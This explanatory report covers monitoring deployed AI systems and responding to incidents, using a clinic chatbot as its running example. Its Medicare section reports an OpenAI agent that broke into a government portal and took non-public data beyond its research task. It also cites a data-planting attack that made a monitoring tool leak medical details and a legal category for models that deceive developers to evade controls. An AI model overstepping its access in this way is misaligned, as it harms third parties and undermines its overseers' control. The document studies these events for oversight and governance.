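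In a test on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the raw text, about 1.5% of the summaries of single conversations, and none of the final cluster descriptions. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume when estimating costs, 5,000 conversations would yield only 50 descriptions. By the rule of three, finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. An automated checker did the scoring, though it had reached 98% accuracy on 1,237 test examples.

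Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy in two ways. First, reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The most common fault was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation. They also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of conversations clearly did not belong in their assigned cluster. Second, the team had a model write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the correct one of 20 headings, compared with 5% expected from guessing. On another artificial set, about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. This figure is more relevant to safety monitoring, although the team attributes part of the drop to overlapping categories and to the model's tendency to avoid writing convincing harmful examples.

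Clio's main strength is finding patterns across conversations that each look innocent. It revealed a network of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. In the clinic, a cluster of patients all asking whether to halve the same tablet might be traced to a badly worded leaflet. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, and that many conversations would cover the clinic's whole year.

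Clio is poor at finding rare events because it needs many similar conversations to form a cluster, so a single extreme misuse may never appear in its results. It can't establish what users intended or did afterwards, and finding no problem does not prove that none exists. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off two protections for individuals, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

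#### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since used Clio and similar tools to study education, work and health. Anthropic renamed Clio Anthropic Insights and in 2026 let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic, the Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations, and that they usually adapted the output instead of using it verbatim. These findings describe how people rely on the system, which lists of topics don't show.

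The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, which are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations anyone can read, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic, which is less casual.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes several ways that clustering conversations can mislead. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong in every one, and may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a label can sound worse than the typical conversation under it. Two runs on the same data give different clusters, and each conversation is assigned to only one,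 although about 10% of conversations cover several topics. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to explain what each category contains. It adds that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to topics, and not to judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. A monitoring team would be wise to follow this advice, because a finding such as "clusters about harmful advice doubled" would probably be reported to managers, even though the clustering method itself could have produced it.

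How well Clio protects privacy remains in dispute. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published clusters, and the team failed to identify any. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, planted conversations in the data of their own copy of Clio and got it to reveal medical details from some artificial patient chats. The share of chats at risk fell steeply as the dataset grew, but a few remained exposed even in the largest one. They argue that the Imperial audit did not rule out such an attack, and that only formal mathematical guarantees, such as those of the Urania system, would settle the matter. Anthropic replies that outsiders learn the dates of a sample only after the study, and that planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling and pass human review. It considers the attack possible but the effort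 far out of proportion to the reward.

Anthropic's argument is fairly persuasive for a company with millions of users. A clinic with 2,000 conversations a week has less protection because its datasets are small and its patients may know one another. It should set a high minimum cluster size and keep the descriptions inside the clinic.

### Spotting a gradual change

Once the clinic has a weekly count, it must decide when a change is real. A simple limit, such as "investigate if medication questions exceed 10%", will miss a slow climb until it is well advanced. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small excesses from week to week:

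S = max(0, previous S + this week's value − baseline − allowance)

The allowance is the excess the clinic will ignore in any one week. Taking the larger of zero and the sum keeps quiet weeks from offsetting later rises. The clinic sets the baseline at 5% and the allowance at one percentage point, and it raises an alarm when S exceeds 5.

| Week | Share of medication questions | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
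| 1 | 5% | 0 + 5 − 5 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | 0 + 6 − 5 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7% | 0 + 7 − 5 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8% | 1 + 8 − 5 − 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 9% | 3 + 9 − 5 − 1 = 6 | 6 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off in week five, while the share is still below the simple 10% limit. A steady share of 7% would trigger it in week six, but a steady 6% never would.

The chart's settings have to suit the number of conversations. With 2,000 conversations a week, a 5% share typically varies by about half a percentage point by chance, so an allowance of one point covers most of the random variation. With only 50 a week, it varies by about three points, and the same chart would give a false alarm every few months. A small clinic could total its figures monthly instead, but it would detect problems later.

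### From a signal to a revised plan

The clinic's manager should first rule out a fault in the measurement. A supplier's update to the classifier could have moved questions about vaccinations from "appointments" to "medication", which would produce the same rise on the chart. If the old and new classifiers label a few hundred stored conversations the same way, the rise is probably real.

A nurse then reads 100 of the recent medication conversations and compares them with some from the launch period. She finds that many of the recent ones start from a link in the clinic's new text-message reminders for repeat prescriptions. Patients take the link as an invitation to ask about their medicines, and more of them now ask about combining two drugs. According to the log, the model version has not changed.

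With medication questions at 9% and the error rates assumed at launch, the overall rate of harmful answers rises from 0.195% to 0.271%, or from about four a week to a little over five if each conversation contains one answer. The increase is modest, but the share of medication questions is still climbing, and questions about combining drugs are probably riskier than average. The clinic could remove the link, block medication questions, have a professional check the answers, or accept the risk. It decides to keep the link and send questions about combining drugs to a pharmacist.

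This stage is easy to neglect. One participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The clinic's plan should name the person who may restrict the chatbot and a deputy to cover absences. The clinic should also record any decision to do nothing, with the reason, so that the next person to see the same alarm doesn't have to start from the beginning.

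Finally, the clinic revises the plan. It adds the pharmacist's waiting time as an indicator, puts some of the new questions into its test set and asks to be told about future text-message campaigns before they start. Moving the baseline from 5% to 9% would stop the alarm, but doing this after every alarm would gradually lead the clinic to accept any level of use. The clinic could instead start a new chart at 9%, keep the original 5% on it for comparison and set a date for deciding whether the higher share is acceptable.

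### What "continuous" means

"Does continuous really mean continuous?" asked one of the NIST participants. For most checks it does not. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers arrange automated detection in layers. Fast filters screen requests and answers as they occur, slower and more thorough classifiers examine what the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of the combined logs look for failures that the quick checks can't detect. The clinic's version might look like this:

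| When | Check |
|---|---|
| Every request | Record the model version; show an emergency number if a message mentions chest pain |
| Every day | Staff read conversations flagged as emergencies |
| Every week | Update the chart of medication questions; read new complaints |
| Every month | A nurse reads 200 medication answers |
| Every quarter | Survey patients, observe the reception desk and review the thresholds |
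| After a change | Repeat the main checks when the supplier changes the model or the clinic adds documents or tools |

How often to check depends on how quickly harm builds up and how quickly someone can respond. With weekly checks, a fault that affects 1% of conversations would reach 20 of the clinic's patients before the next check. On a service with a million conversations a day, it would affect 70,000 conversations in the same time. Checking more often than anyone can act achieves little, and a daily chart of the clinic's medication questions would mostly show noise.

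The clinic needs both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by events. NIST's participants discussed which of the two should determine when monitoring happens. A new model can arrive the day after the monthly review, and a slow change in who uses the chatbot involves no single event that would trigger one.

### Alert overload, and who should review

The emergency classifier flags about 12 of the clinic's conversations a week, of which ten are false alarms. A receptionist can easily read them all. On a service with a million conversations a day, the same classifier would produce 6,000 flags daily. At five minutes each, reading them would take 500 hours, a full day's work for more than 60 people, and most of that time would go to false alarms. Reviewers who find nothing in five out of six cases may also start to skim.

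Besides raising the threshold for a flag, a team could have a slower, more capable model check the flags first. Suppose this model keeps 90% of the real emergencies and removes 90% of the false alarms. The clinic's 600 flags for the year would fall to about 140, of which nearly two thirds would be real. However, the two stages together would find only about 90 of the 126 emergencies, compared with 101 for the first stage alone. The calculation assumes that the two models' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if both come from the same company and misread the same slang.

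Comparing two automated ratings can at least show where human review is needed. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each cluster with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the team found clusters of harmless conversations that the classifiers repeatedly flagged, including advice on CVs and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. Correcting the classifiers' error on one of these clusters can remove thousands of false alarms. The team also found that the classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation.

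Automated review suits frequent, well-defined checks on large volumes, while people are better used on disputed cases, new kinds of problem and decisions with serious consequences. There is little evidence for a more precise division. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry practice, found only weak evidence that many monitoring methods work, especially for generative AI, where vendors often report that customers use a tool without any formal evaluation of it. It recommends judging a method by its accuracy, how late it detects a problem, what share of its alerts are real and how much human effort it needs. The clinic can apply these measures to its own monitoring, where the chart took five weeks to show a problem and one in six emergency flags was real.

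The cases that no classifier flags are the hardest to check. The 25 missed emergencies are among 99,400 unflagged conversations, and the nurse would have to read about 12,000 of those at random for a 95% chance of finding one. She would do better to read conversations that scored just below the threshold and to search the log for patients the clinic knows went to hospital.

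## How does monitoring differ from incident response?

Incident response begins when someone learns or suspects that an AI system has caused harm. Suppose a hospital pharmacist phones the clinic about a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has arrived with internal bleeding. She had asked the clinic's chatbot whether she could take Nurofen for her back, and the reply said yes. Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. The clinic's response might go like this:

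1. Detection: the clinic learns of the case from the pharmacist, because none of its own checks had caught it.
2. Triage: the manager finds the conversation in the log, rules out a false alarm, grades the case as severe and calls the supplier.
3. Containment: the clinic stops the chatbot from answering medication questions, keeps bookings running and saves the logs before anything overwrites them.
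4. Investigation: the chatbot should have passed the question to a pharmacist, but the rule for doing so recognises only generic drug names. A receptionist had approved the reply within four seconds.
5. Notification: the clinic informs the patient, the hospital and, if the law requires it, an authority.
6. Repair: the supplier adds brand names to the rule and tests it, and the clinic switches medication answers back on.
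7. Review: staff work out why nobody had thought of brand names and change how they approve replies.

Software companies often use a shorter sequence. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, describe four steps at Microsoft: detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. Mitigation means getting the service working again, which doesn't always remove the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the high-severity incidents they examined, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. Engineers more often improvised a fix (22.4%) or went back to an earlier version (15.2%), and 19.7% of incidents cleared up without intervention.

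The clinic started its seven steps only because the pharmacist called. Monitoring needs no such event. The nurse reads her 200 medication answers every month whether or not anyone has complained. Incident response deals with a single case, here one patient and one reply, while monitoring deals with all uses of the system, most of which went well. A case closes once the clinic has repaired the fault and reviewed what happened, but monitoring continues for as long as the chatbot is in use.

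### What counts as an incident, and how soon must someone report it?

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident, and Sidhu and colleagues compare several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm, though the AI system may have caused it only indirectly. If the receptionist had stopped the Nurofen reply, the event could have gone into the database but would not have met the OECD's definition.

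Laws that require reports use narrower terms. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers a "serious incident", and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers a "critical safety incident". The deadlines depend on the type of harm or danger:

| Law | Event | Latest time for a report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (a breach of EU law affecting people in several member states) | 2 days |
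| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

The European deadlines are outer limits. According to the text on activeMind.legal, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A clinic that deploys the system and waits a week to tell the provider could therefore use up nearly half of the provider's 15 days.

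Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, a legal category that leaves out many chatbots. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, the European Commission's draft guidance would have companies use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights and report everything else under the sector's own rules, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

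SB 53 defines four categories of critical safety incident. Three require harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version would have set a much higher bar, tied to death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage.

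Article 73 does not cover near misses, while the two state laws cover one dangerous kind. None of the three would require a report about a wrong drug answer that a receptionist caught in time. Legislators have a reason to leave such events out, since authorities may have to read every report by hand. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. If a nurse catches nine in ten harmful errors, there are nine near misses for every error that reaches a patient, and a clinic that records only the harms loses most of its evidence about how the chatbot fails.

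### What incident records leave out

An incident database contains reports of harm but not the total number of conversations, so it can't be used on its own to calculate the rate of reports. Suppose a provider receives 20 reports in a year with 100,000 conversations, and 40 the next year with 300,000. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 20 to about 13 per 100,000 conversations.

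Even the denominator isn't enough if people's willingness to report changes:

number of reports = uses × harm rate × share of harms that someone reports

If that share stayed the same, the 40 reports in the example mean the harm rate fell by a third. The same 40 reports would mean it rose by a third if the share halved, perhaps because the provider moved its complaint form to a less visible page.

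Microsoft's incident records are a real example of this problem. Chen and colleagues found that incidents in its generative AI services rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, compared with the GPT-3.5 period. They plausibly attribute the rise to millions of new users. But the paper omits the actual counts because of company policy, so readers can't calculate whether incidents per user rose or fell.

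Incident records also miss harms that are small for each person. For example, a new model might make patients with mild symptoms slightly less inclined to see a doctor, so that the share of conversations ending in a booking falls from 30% to 29.8%. Over a million conversations, that is 2,000 fewer bookings. Hardly anyone would report it, because each patient would have decided not to book. A provider could find the change by comparing booking rates under the old and new models, but it would need about 950,000 conversations on each model for a fall of this size to be three times the typical chance variation. The clinic, with 100,000 conversations a year, would need more than nine years per model to collect that many.

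Reports have an advantage when the provider's data doesn't capture the harm. Sidhu and colleagues argue that providers and deployers may both be unable to detect some diffuse harms, and that finding these depends entirely on the people affected. That seems right when, for example, a tenant loses a deposit after following a chatbot's advice, since the conversation ends long before the loss. But the tenant can report the harm only if they connect the loss to the advice.

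Public databases also depend heavily on attention. The OECD's incident monitor collects its cases from news media, so an error that no journalist writes about is unlikely to appear there. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more contributions. This improves coverage, but the number of recorded incidents can rise because volunteers submitted more reports. Researchers also have not settled how to count a recurring failure, so a faulty answer given to 300 patients could count as one incident or 300.

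#### Do recorded incidents trigger legal duties?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that legal monitoring and reporting duties were working when AI systems failed. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, excluding deliberate misuse, scams, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance. They then ran an automated, largely keyword-based analysis of the case details and news reports to look for evidence of compliance with European and American frameworks.

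In 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires. Of the incidents serious enough for Article 73, 82.9% had no evidence of a report to an authority. Some form of recall, suspension or removal followed 57.5% of all incidents, though these measures were mostly reactive.

These figures are weak evidence that companies broke the rules. A journalist covering a chatbot scandal has little reason to describe the company's monitoring plan, and the public may never hear of a report to a regulator. Most of the incidents also happened before the European duties applied to anyone. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still gave August 2026 as the start date for the reporting rules. Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from a legal finding of non-compliance.

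Mumtaz and colleagues found that organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring, while outsiders discovered the rest. Of those 24, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders discovered. Much of this gap comes from the method, because the way an incident was detected was itself one of the two indicators of compliance, so the gap is not strong support for internal monitoring. The database probably also misses many incidents that companies find and fix quietly, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. The study is better read as a description of the public record, in which companies' own monitoring is seldom visible.

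### Time to detect and time to notify: the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released to the Australian parliament, the agent first failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records.

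| Date in 2026 (eastern Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and then at least 29 to notify the agency. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) describes the breach as the latest of the company's incidents to go unnoticed for months. The two delays need different remedies. More frequent log reviews, or an alarm when an agent keeps trying to get past a block, could have shortened the delay in detection. Notifying the agency sooner required a decision to tell it and a quick way to reach it.

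A legal deadline mainly affects the second delay. If Australia had required a report within 15 days of awareness, and OpenAI became aware on 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before the email. The 54 days before 12 August would not have broken such a rule. A company that seldom checks its logs can meet every deadline that runs from awareness, because it becomes aware of few incidents. This is one reason for the law to require monitoring as well as reporting.

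Copying the European or Californian definitions would probably not have been enough. Nobody died or was injured, the breach did not cause serious and irreversible disruption, and nothing in the released documents suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI to escape its controls.

The notification was also slow to reach the right people. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, where the email waited almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email. The breach involved both model behavior and a traditional security vulnerability, and a participant in NIST's workshops had asked where to report each: "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?"

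The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's later *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government's procedures, which suited malicious attacks but were not designed to identify and handle a novel incident like this. It recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting on AI safety. In November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards that would include reporting of AI security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

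OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the breach "during internal training and evaluation", so the agent was not a released product and the breach was not, strictly speaking, a failure of post-market monitoring. The distinction between the two delays still applies to released systems.

### Why monitoring and response need each other

The line between monitoring and incident response may be less firm than this suggests, because reports of harm are among the best information that monitoring has, and some failures come to light in no other way. The analysis by Chen and colleagues mentioned earlier covered hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of those incidents, compared with 13.7% in the company's other cloud services.

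The monitors were less mature for generative AI. Nearly half of the services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. The monitors' alarms were false more often (11.0%) than reports from people (6.6%). Users were often the ones to report bad answers, which makes sense because a monitor that counts failed requests will not detect a fluent reply that gives the wrong dose.

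The 38.3% figure includes reports from Microsoft's own engineers as well as from customers, and it covers only Microsoft, with data ending in early 2024. Most of the incidents had little to do with harmful content. Among high-severity incidents, 49.8% involved slow or failing services, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and 14.5% involved invalid output, including faults in content filters. The share that only people notice could well be higher for harmful advice, but the study doesn't measure it.

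Monitoring also achieves little if nobody can act on what it finds. OpenAI's security team found the Medicare breach through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which was post-market monitoring except that the product had not been released. For the next 29 days, Services Australia could not act on the finding because it still did not know that its portal had a vulnerability. At Microsoft, teams resolved incidents faster when monitors had detected them, partly because the alerts often linked to a troubleshooting guide. Incidents with a guide may have been resolved faster simply because they were familiar, but it is still sensible to prepare the response along with the alert.

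This is a good argument for connecting monitoring and incident response closely, but it doesn't make them interchangeable. A company with an excellent response team and no monitoring would handle every complaint well and still not know how many patients had received a bad answer without complaining.

#### From monitoring to response

The clinic has to decide in advance which findings go to the response team. A slow rise in medication questions doesn't need to go there, because there is no event to contain and no particular patient to call. A single reply that could have seriously injured someone should go to the team immediately, even if the monthly error count is normal. Eight harmful errors in the nurse's sample of 200 require both monitoring and incident response. The total is evidence of how the system is performing (the previous section explains how the clinic set the threshold for it),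 and each error reached a patient who may need a phone call.

Monitoring also supplies the evidence for the investigation, since nobody can create logs after the event. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend recording an agent's actions, changes to its permissions and the safeguards that were supposed to be in place. The clinic could explain the Nurofen reply only because its log contained the question, the routing decision and the time of the receptionist's approval.

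#### From response to monitoring

Once the investigators know that the rule missed brand names, the clinic can search for other patients with the same problem. Suppose it finds 100 similar questions from the past 20 weeks, nine of which got unsafe replies. One of those replies went to the woman in hospital, and the clinic phones the other eight patients. If it had looked only at her case, it would have called none of them. The search also gives the clinic the denominator it lacked, so it can calculate that 9% of answers to this kind of question were unsafe.

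The clinic then adds brand-name questions to its monitoring plan and checks whether the repair works in real use. About five of these questions arrive each week. By the rule of three, the nurse would have to read 60 of the new replies without finding an unsafe one to be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe replies was below 5%, which would take 12 weeks. The supplier may close its case the day after the new rule passes its tests, so someone at the clinic needs to keep reading the replies after that.

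## How does monitoring differ from measuring the quality of outputs?

The clinic's supplier carried out a performance evaluation when it tested its new rule for brand names. The evaluation needed a sample of tasks (say, 300 questions that mention a medicine by brand), a standard (each question should go to a pharmacist), a scorer (a program that checks where each question went) and a score (the percentage that went to a pharmacist). Other measurements of output quality have the same four parts, and the result depends on how the evaluator chooses each one.

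Prose is harder to score than routing. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three recent models on patients' questions about breathing problems. The researchers had decided in advance how urgently each patient should seek care, and which other answers they would accept. A seller could truthfully quote any of three results for ChatGPT-5.5. It gave the exact level of urgency in 77.3% of its 150 responses, and an exact or acceptable level in 88.7%. In the 50 responses about high-risk cases, it gave an exact or acceptable level 84.0% of the time.

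A single score can also hide where a fault lies. If the clinic's chatbot misstates a dose, it may have found the wrong leaflet or misread the right one. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* recommends scoring the search and the writing separately. An agent can take an unsafe action and still give a correct final answer, so a score based only on the answer can miss the action.

### Who scores the answers, and in what format

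Expert review comes closest to real-world judgement, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a November 2026 paper written mostly by Google employees. But experts are slow, and two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more. An autorater, a language model that scores answers using a written marking scheme, can get through far more of them. Autoraters tend to favour long answers and answers like their own, so developers have to check them against expert ratings.

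A study's result can depend on whether people or a model review the outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool that warns clinicians in Nairobi about possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed the visits found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. The reduction was 22% when the model GPT-4.1 reviewed them. The tool ran on another OpenAI model, so GPT-4.1 may have favoured care that followed advice like its own.

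The format of the answer matters too, as a dispute over OpenAI's ChatGPT Health shows. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases and a four-level scale from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". It reported that the product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. The test instructions required a single-letter answer and ruled out clarifying questions.

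Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, giving the cases to six newer models but not to ChatGPT Health itself. The 51.6% came from only four cases, each in 16 variants. On the basic version of those four, the newer models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time in the original format and 50% when they answered a patient-style message in their own words. In every free-text failure, the model advised same-day care, which the scorers counted as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency".

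An earlier experiment by the same team had suggested the opposite. On an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right letter in none of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. The reply shows that the 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often real patients get bad advice, so a monitoring team would be wrong to use it as a baseline, though the reply doesn't prove that chatbots triage safely.

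### Fixed tests, repeated tests and live scoring

Timing matters as much as the scorer. The clinic could measure quality in three ways:

| Method | The clinic's version | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark before release | 500 written questions with agreed answers | Whether a new model beats the old one on these questions | Questions that nobody thought to include |
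| The same test, repeated after release | The same 500 questions every Monday | A change in the system, such as a swapped model | A change in what patients ask |
| Scoring of live outputs | A nurse scores 200 real medication answers a month | Errors in replies that patients received | Uses outside the sample, and what patients did next |

Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, and the clinic should keep using them. One risk is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions, so a high score partly reflects memorization. Scoring the model's answers to patients' real questions largely avoids this problem, but those questions have no reference answers to score against.

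### Drift and missing answers

In a traditional prediction system, it helps to separate two kinds of drift. If x is an input and y its correct answer, the probability of meeting the pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Data drift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs. The clinic's growing share of medication questions is an example. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the correct answer to a given input, although some writers use "concept drift" for both. Suppose the clinic cuts the notice it needs for a repeat prescription from five working days to two. Patients ask the same question, but the right answer has changed. Until someone updates the test's answer key, a chatbot will be marked right for saying five days and wrong for saying two.

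Generative systems can also drift through changes in the model, the document search, the tools, user feedback and the rules about what to refuse (*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, 2026). The clinic's log can record a new model version or tool, but it may not show that the supplier has made the model more cautious about medical questions unless someone notices more refusals.

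Teams can look for drift by tracking errors or by comparing recent inputs with older ones. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, tracking errors detects a fall in performance directly but requires correct answers to check outputs against. Comparing inputs doesn't require those answers, but it can flag harmless shifts.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes the second approach in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The system tracks how the mix of queries changes over time, using structured descriptions instead of the queries themselves. It can then generate artificial queries with the current mix, so evaluators have an up-to-date test set without reading anyone's messages. The descriptions carry some information about user satisfaction, but the developers have not yet linked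 them to measures of output quality. An alarm therefore means that use has changed, and someone still has to check whether the answers have got worse.

#### Why correct answers are scarce

A bank that predicts loan defaults eventually learns who defaulted. The ground truth for a generated reply, meaning the correct answer to compare it with, is often harder to get. The clinic might learn only weeks later that a patient's chest pain was a heart attack, or might never learn it. Getting the ground truth may also be expensive, because a pharmacist has to read the reply and perhaps the patient's record. Many outputs have no single correct answer, such as a reply meant to reassure a frightened patient. Good advice can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it, since a patient who goes to hospital in time may never have the heart attack.

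One partial solution is to combine a few human scores with many automated ones. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

estimated error rate = automated rate on all answers + (human rate − automated rate) on the answers a human also read

Suppose an autorater marks 6% of a month's 800 medication answers as harmful. The nurse reads a random 200 of them and finds 3% harmful, while the autorater marked 5% of the same 200. The estimate for the month is 6% + (3% − 5%) = 4%. This is higher than the nurse's 3% because the autorater marked a smaller share of her sample than of the full month, which suggests that her sample had slightly fewer harmful answers than average. If the autorater's marks correlate only weakly with hers, the correction mostly adds noise.

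*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to a stream of questions for a small language model. At a set point, the researchers introduced questions that the model couldn't answer. Adding automated labels significantly shortened the average time to an alarm, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates. However, the change in questions was artificial and abrupt, and a slow decline in one kind of medical advice would be harder to detect.

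### When good answers don't produce good results

Even perfect scoring of outputs would leave out the people who use them. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) measured the difference users make. Ninety-seven doctors, most of them kidney specialists, read difficult written cases and listed up to three diagnoses. The AI group then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their lists.

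| Who made the diagnosis | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 37.2% |
| Doctors after seeing GPT-5's suggestions | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The suggestions helped a great deal, but doctors often didn't adopt correct ones. In 178 responses the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the doctor switched to the correct diagnosis in only 85 of them. Only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Before they saw any suggestion, doctors in the AI group scored 25.4%, well below the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. If so, the tool changed their work before it had produced any output to score.

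An earlier trial with 50 physicians had found almost no benefit. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The gap between clinicians using AI and the AI alone was smaller in *From Tool to Teammate*, where 70 clinicians worked with a system that compared their diagnosis with its own and commented on the disagreements. They averaged 85% or 82%, depending on who gave an opinion first, against 75% with ordinary resources and 90% for the AI alone. All three trials used written cases, so a hospital still has to observe its own doctors to learn what they do with good suggestions.

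Patients face a similar problem with conditional advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free-text answers to their four emergency cases made the recommendation depend on something the patient had to check or report. An answer such as "go to hospital if your peak flow drops below half its usual level" may be excellent medical advice, but it won't help an asthma patient who has no peak flow meter.

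The first version of the Nairobi tool gave good advice, but clinicians often didn't use it. Penda Health, the clinic network that built the tool, reviewed 100 cases and rated 85 of the responses 4 or 5 out of 5. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice, did so in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct suggestions. Penda then redesigned the tool to run in the background and interrupt only for serious problems. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without the new version and found a benefit, which grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

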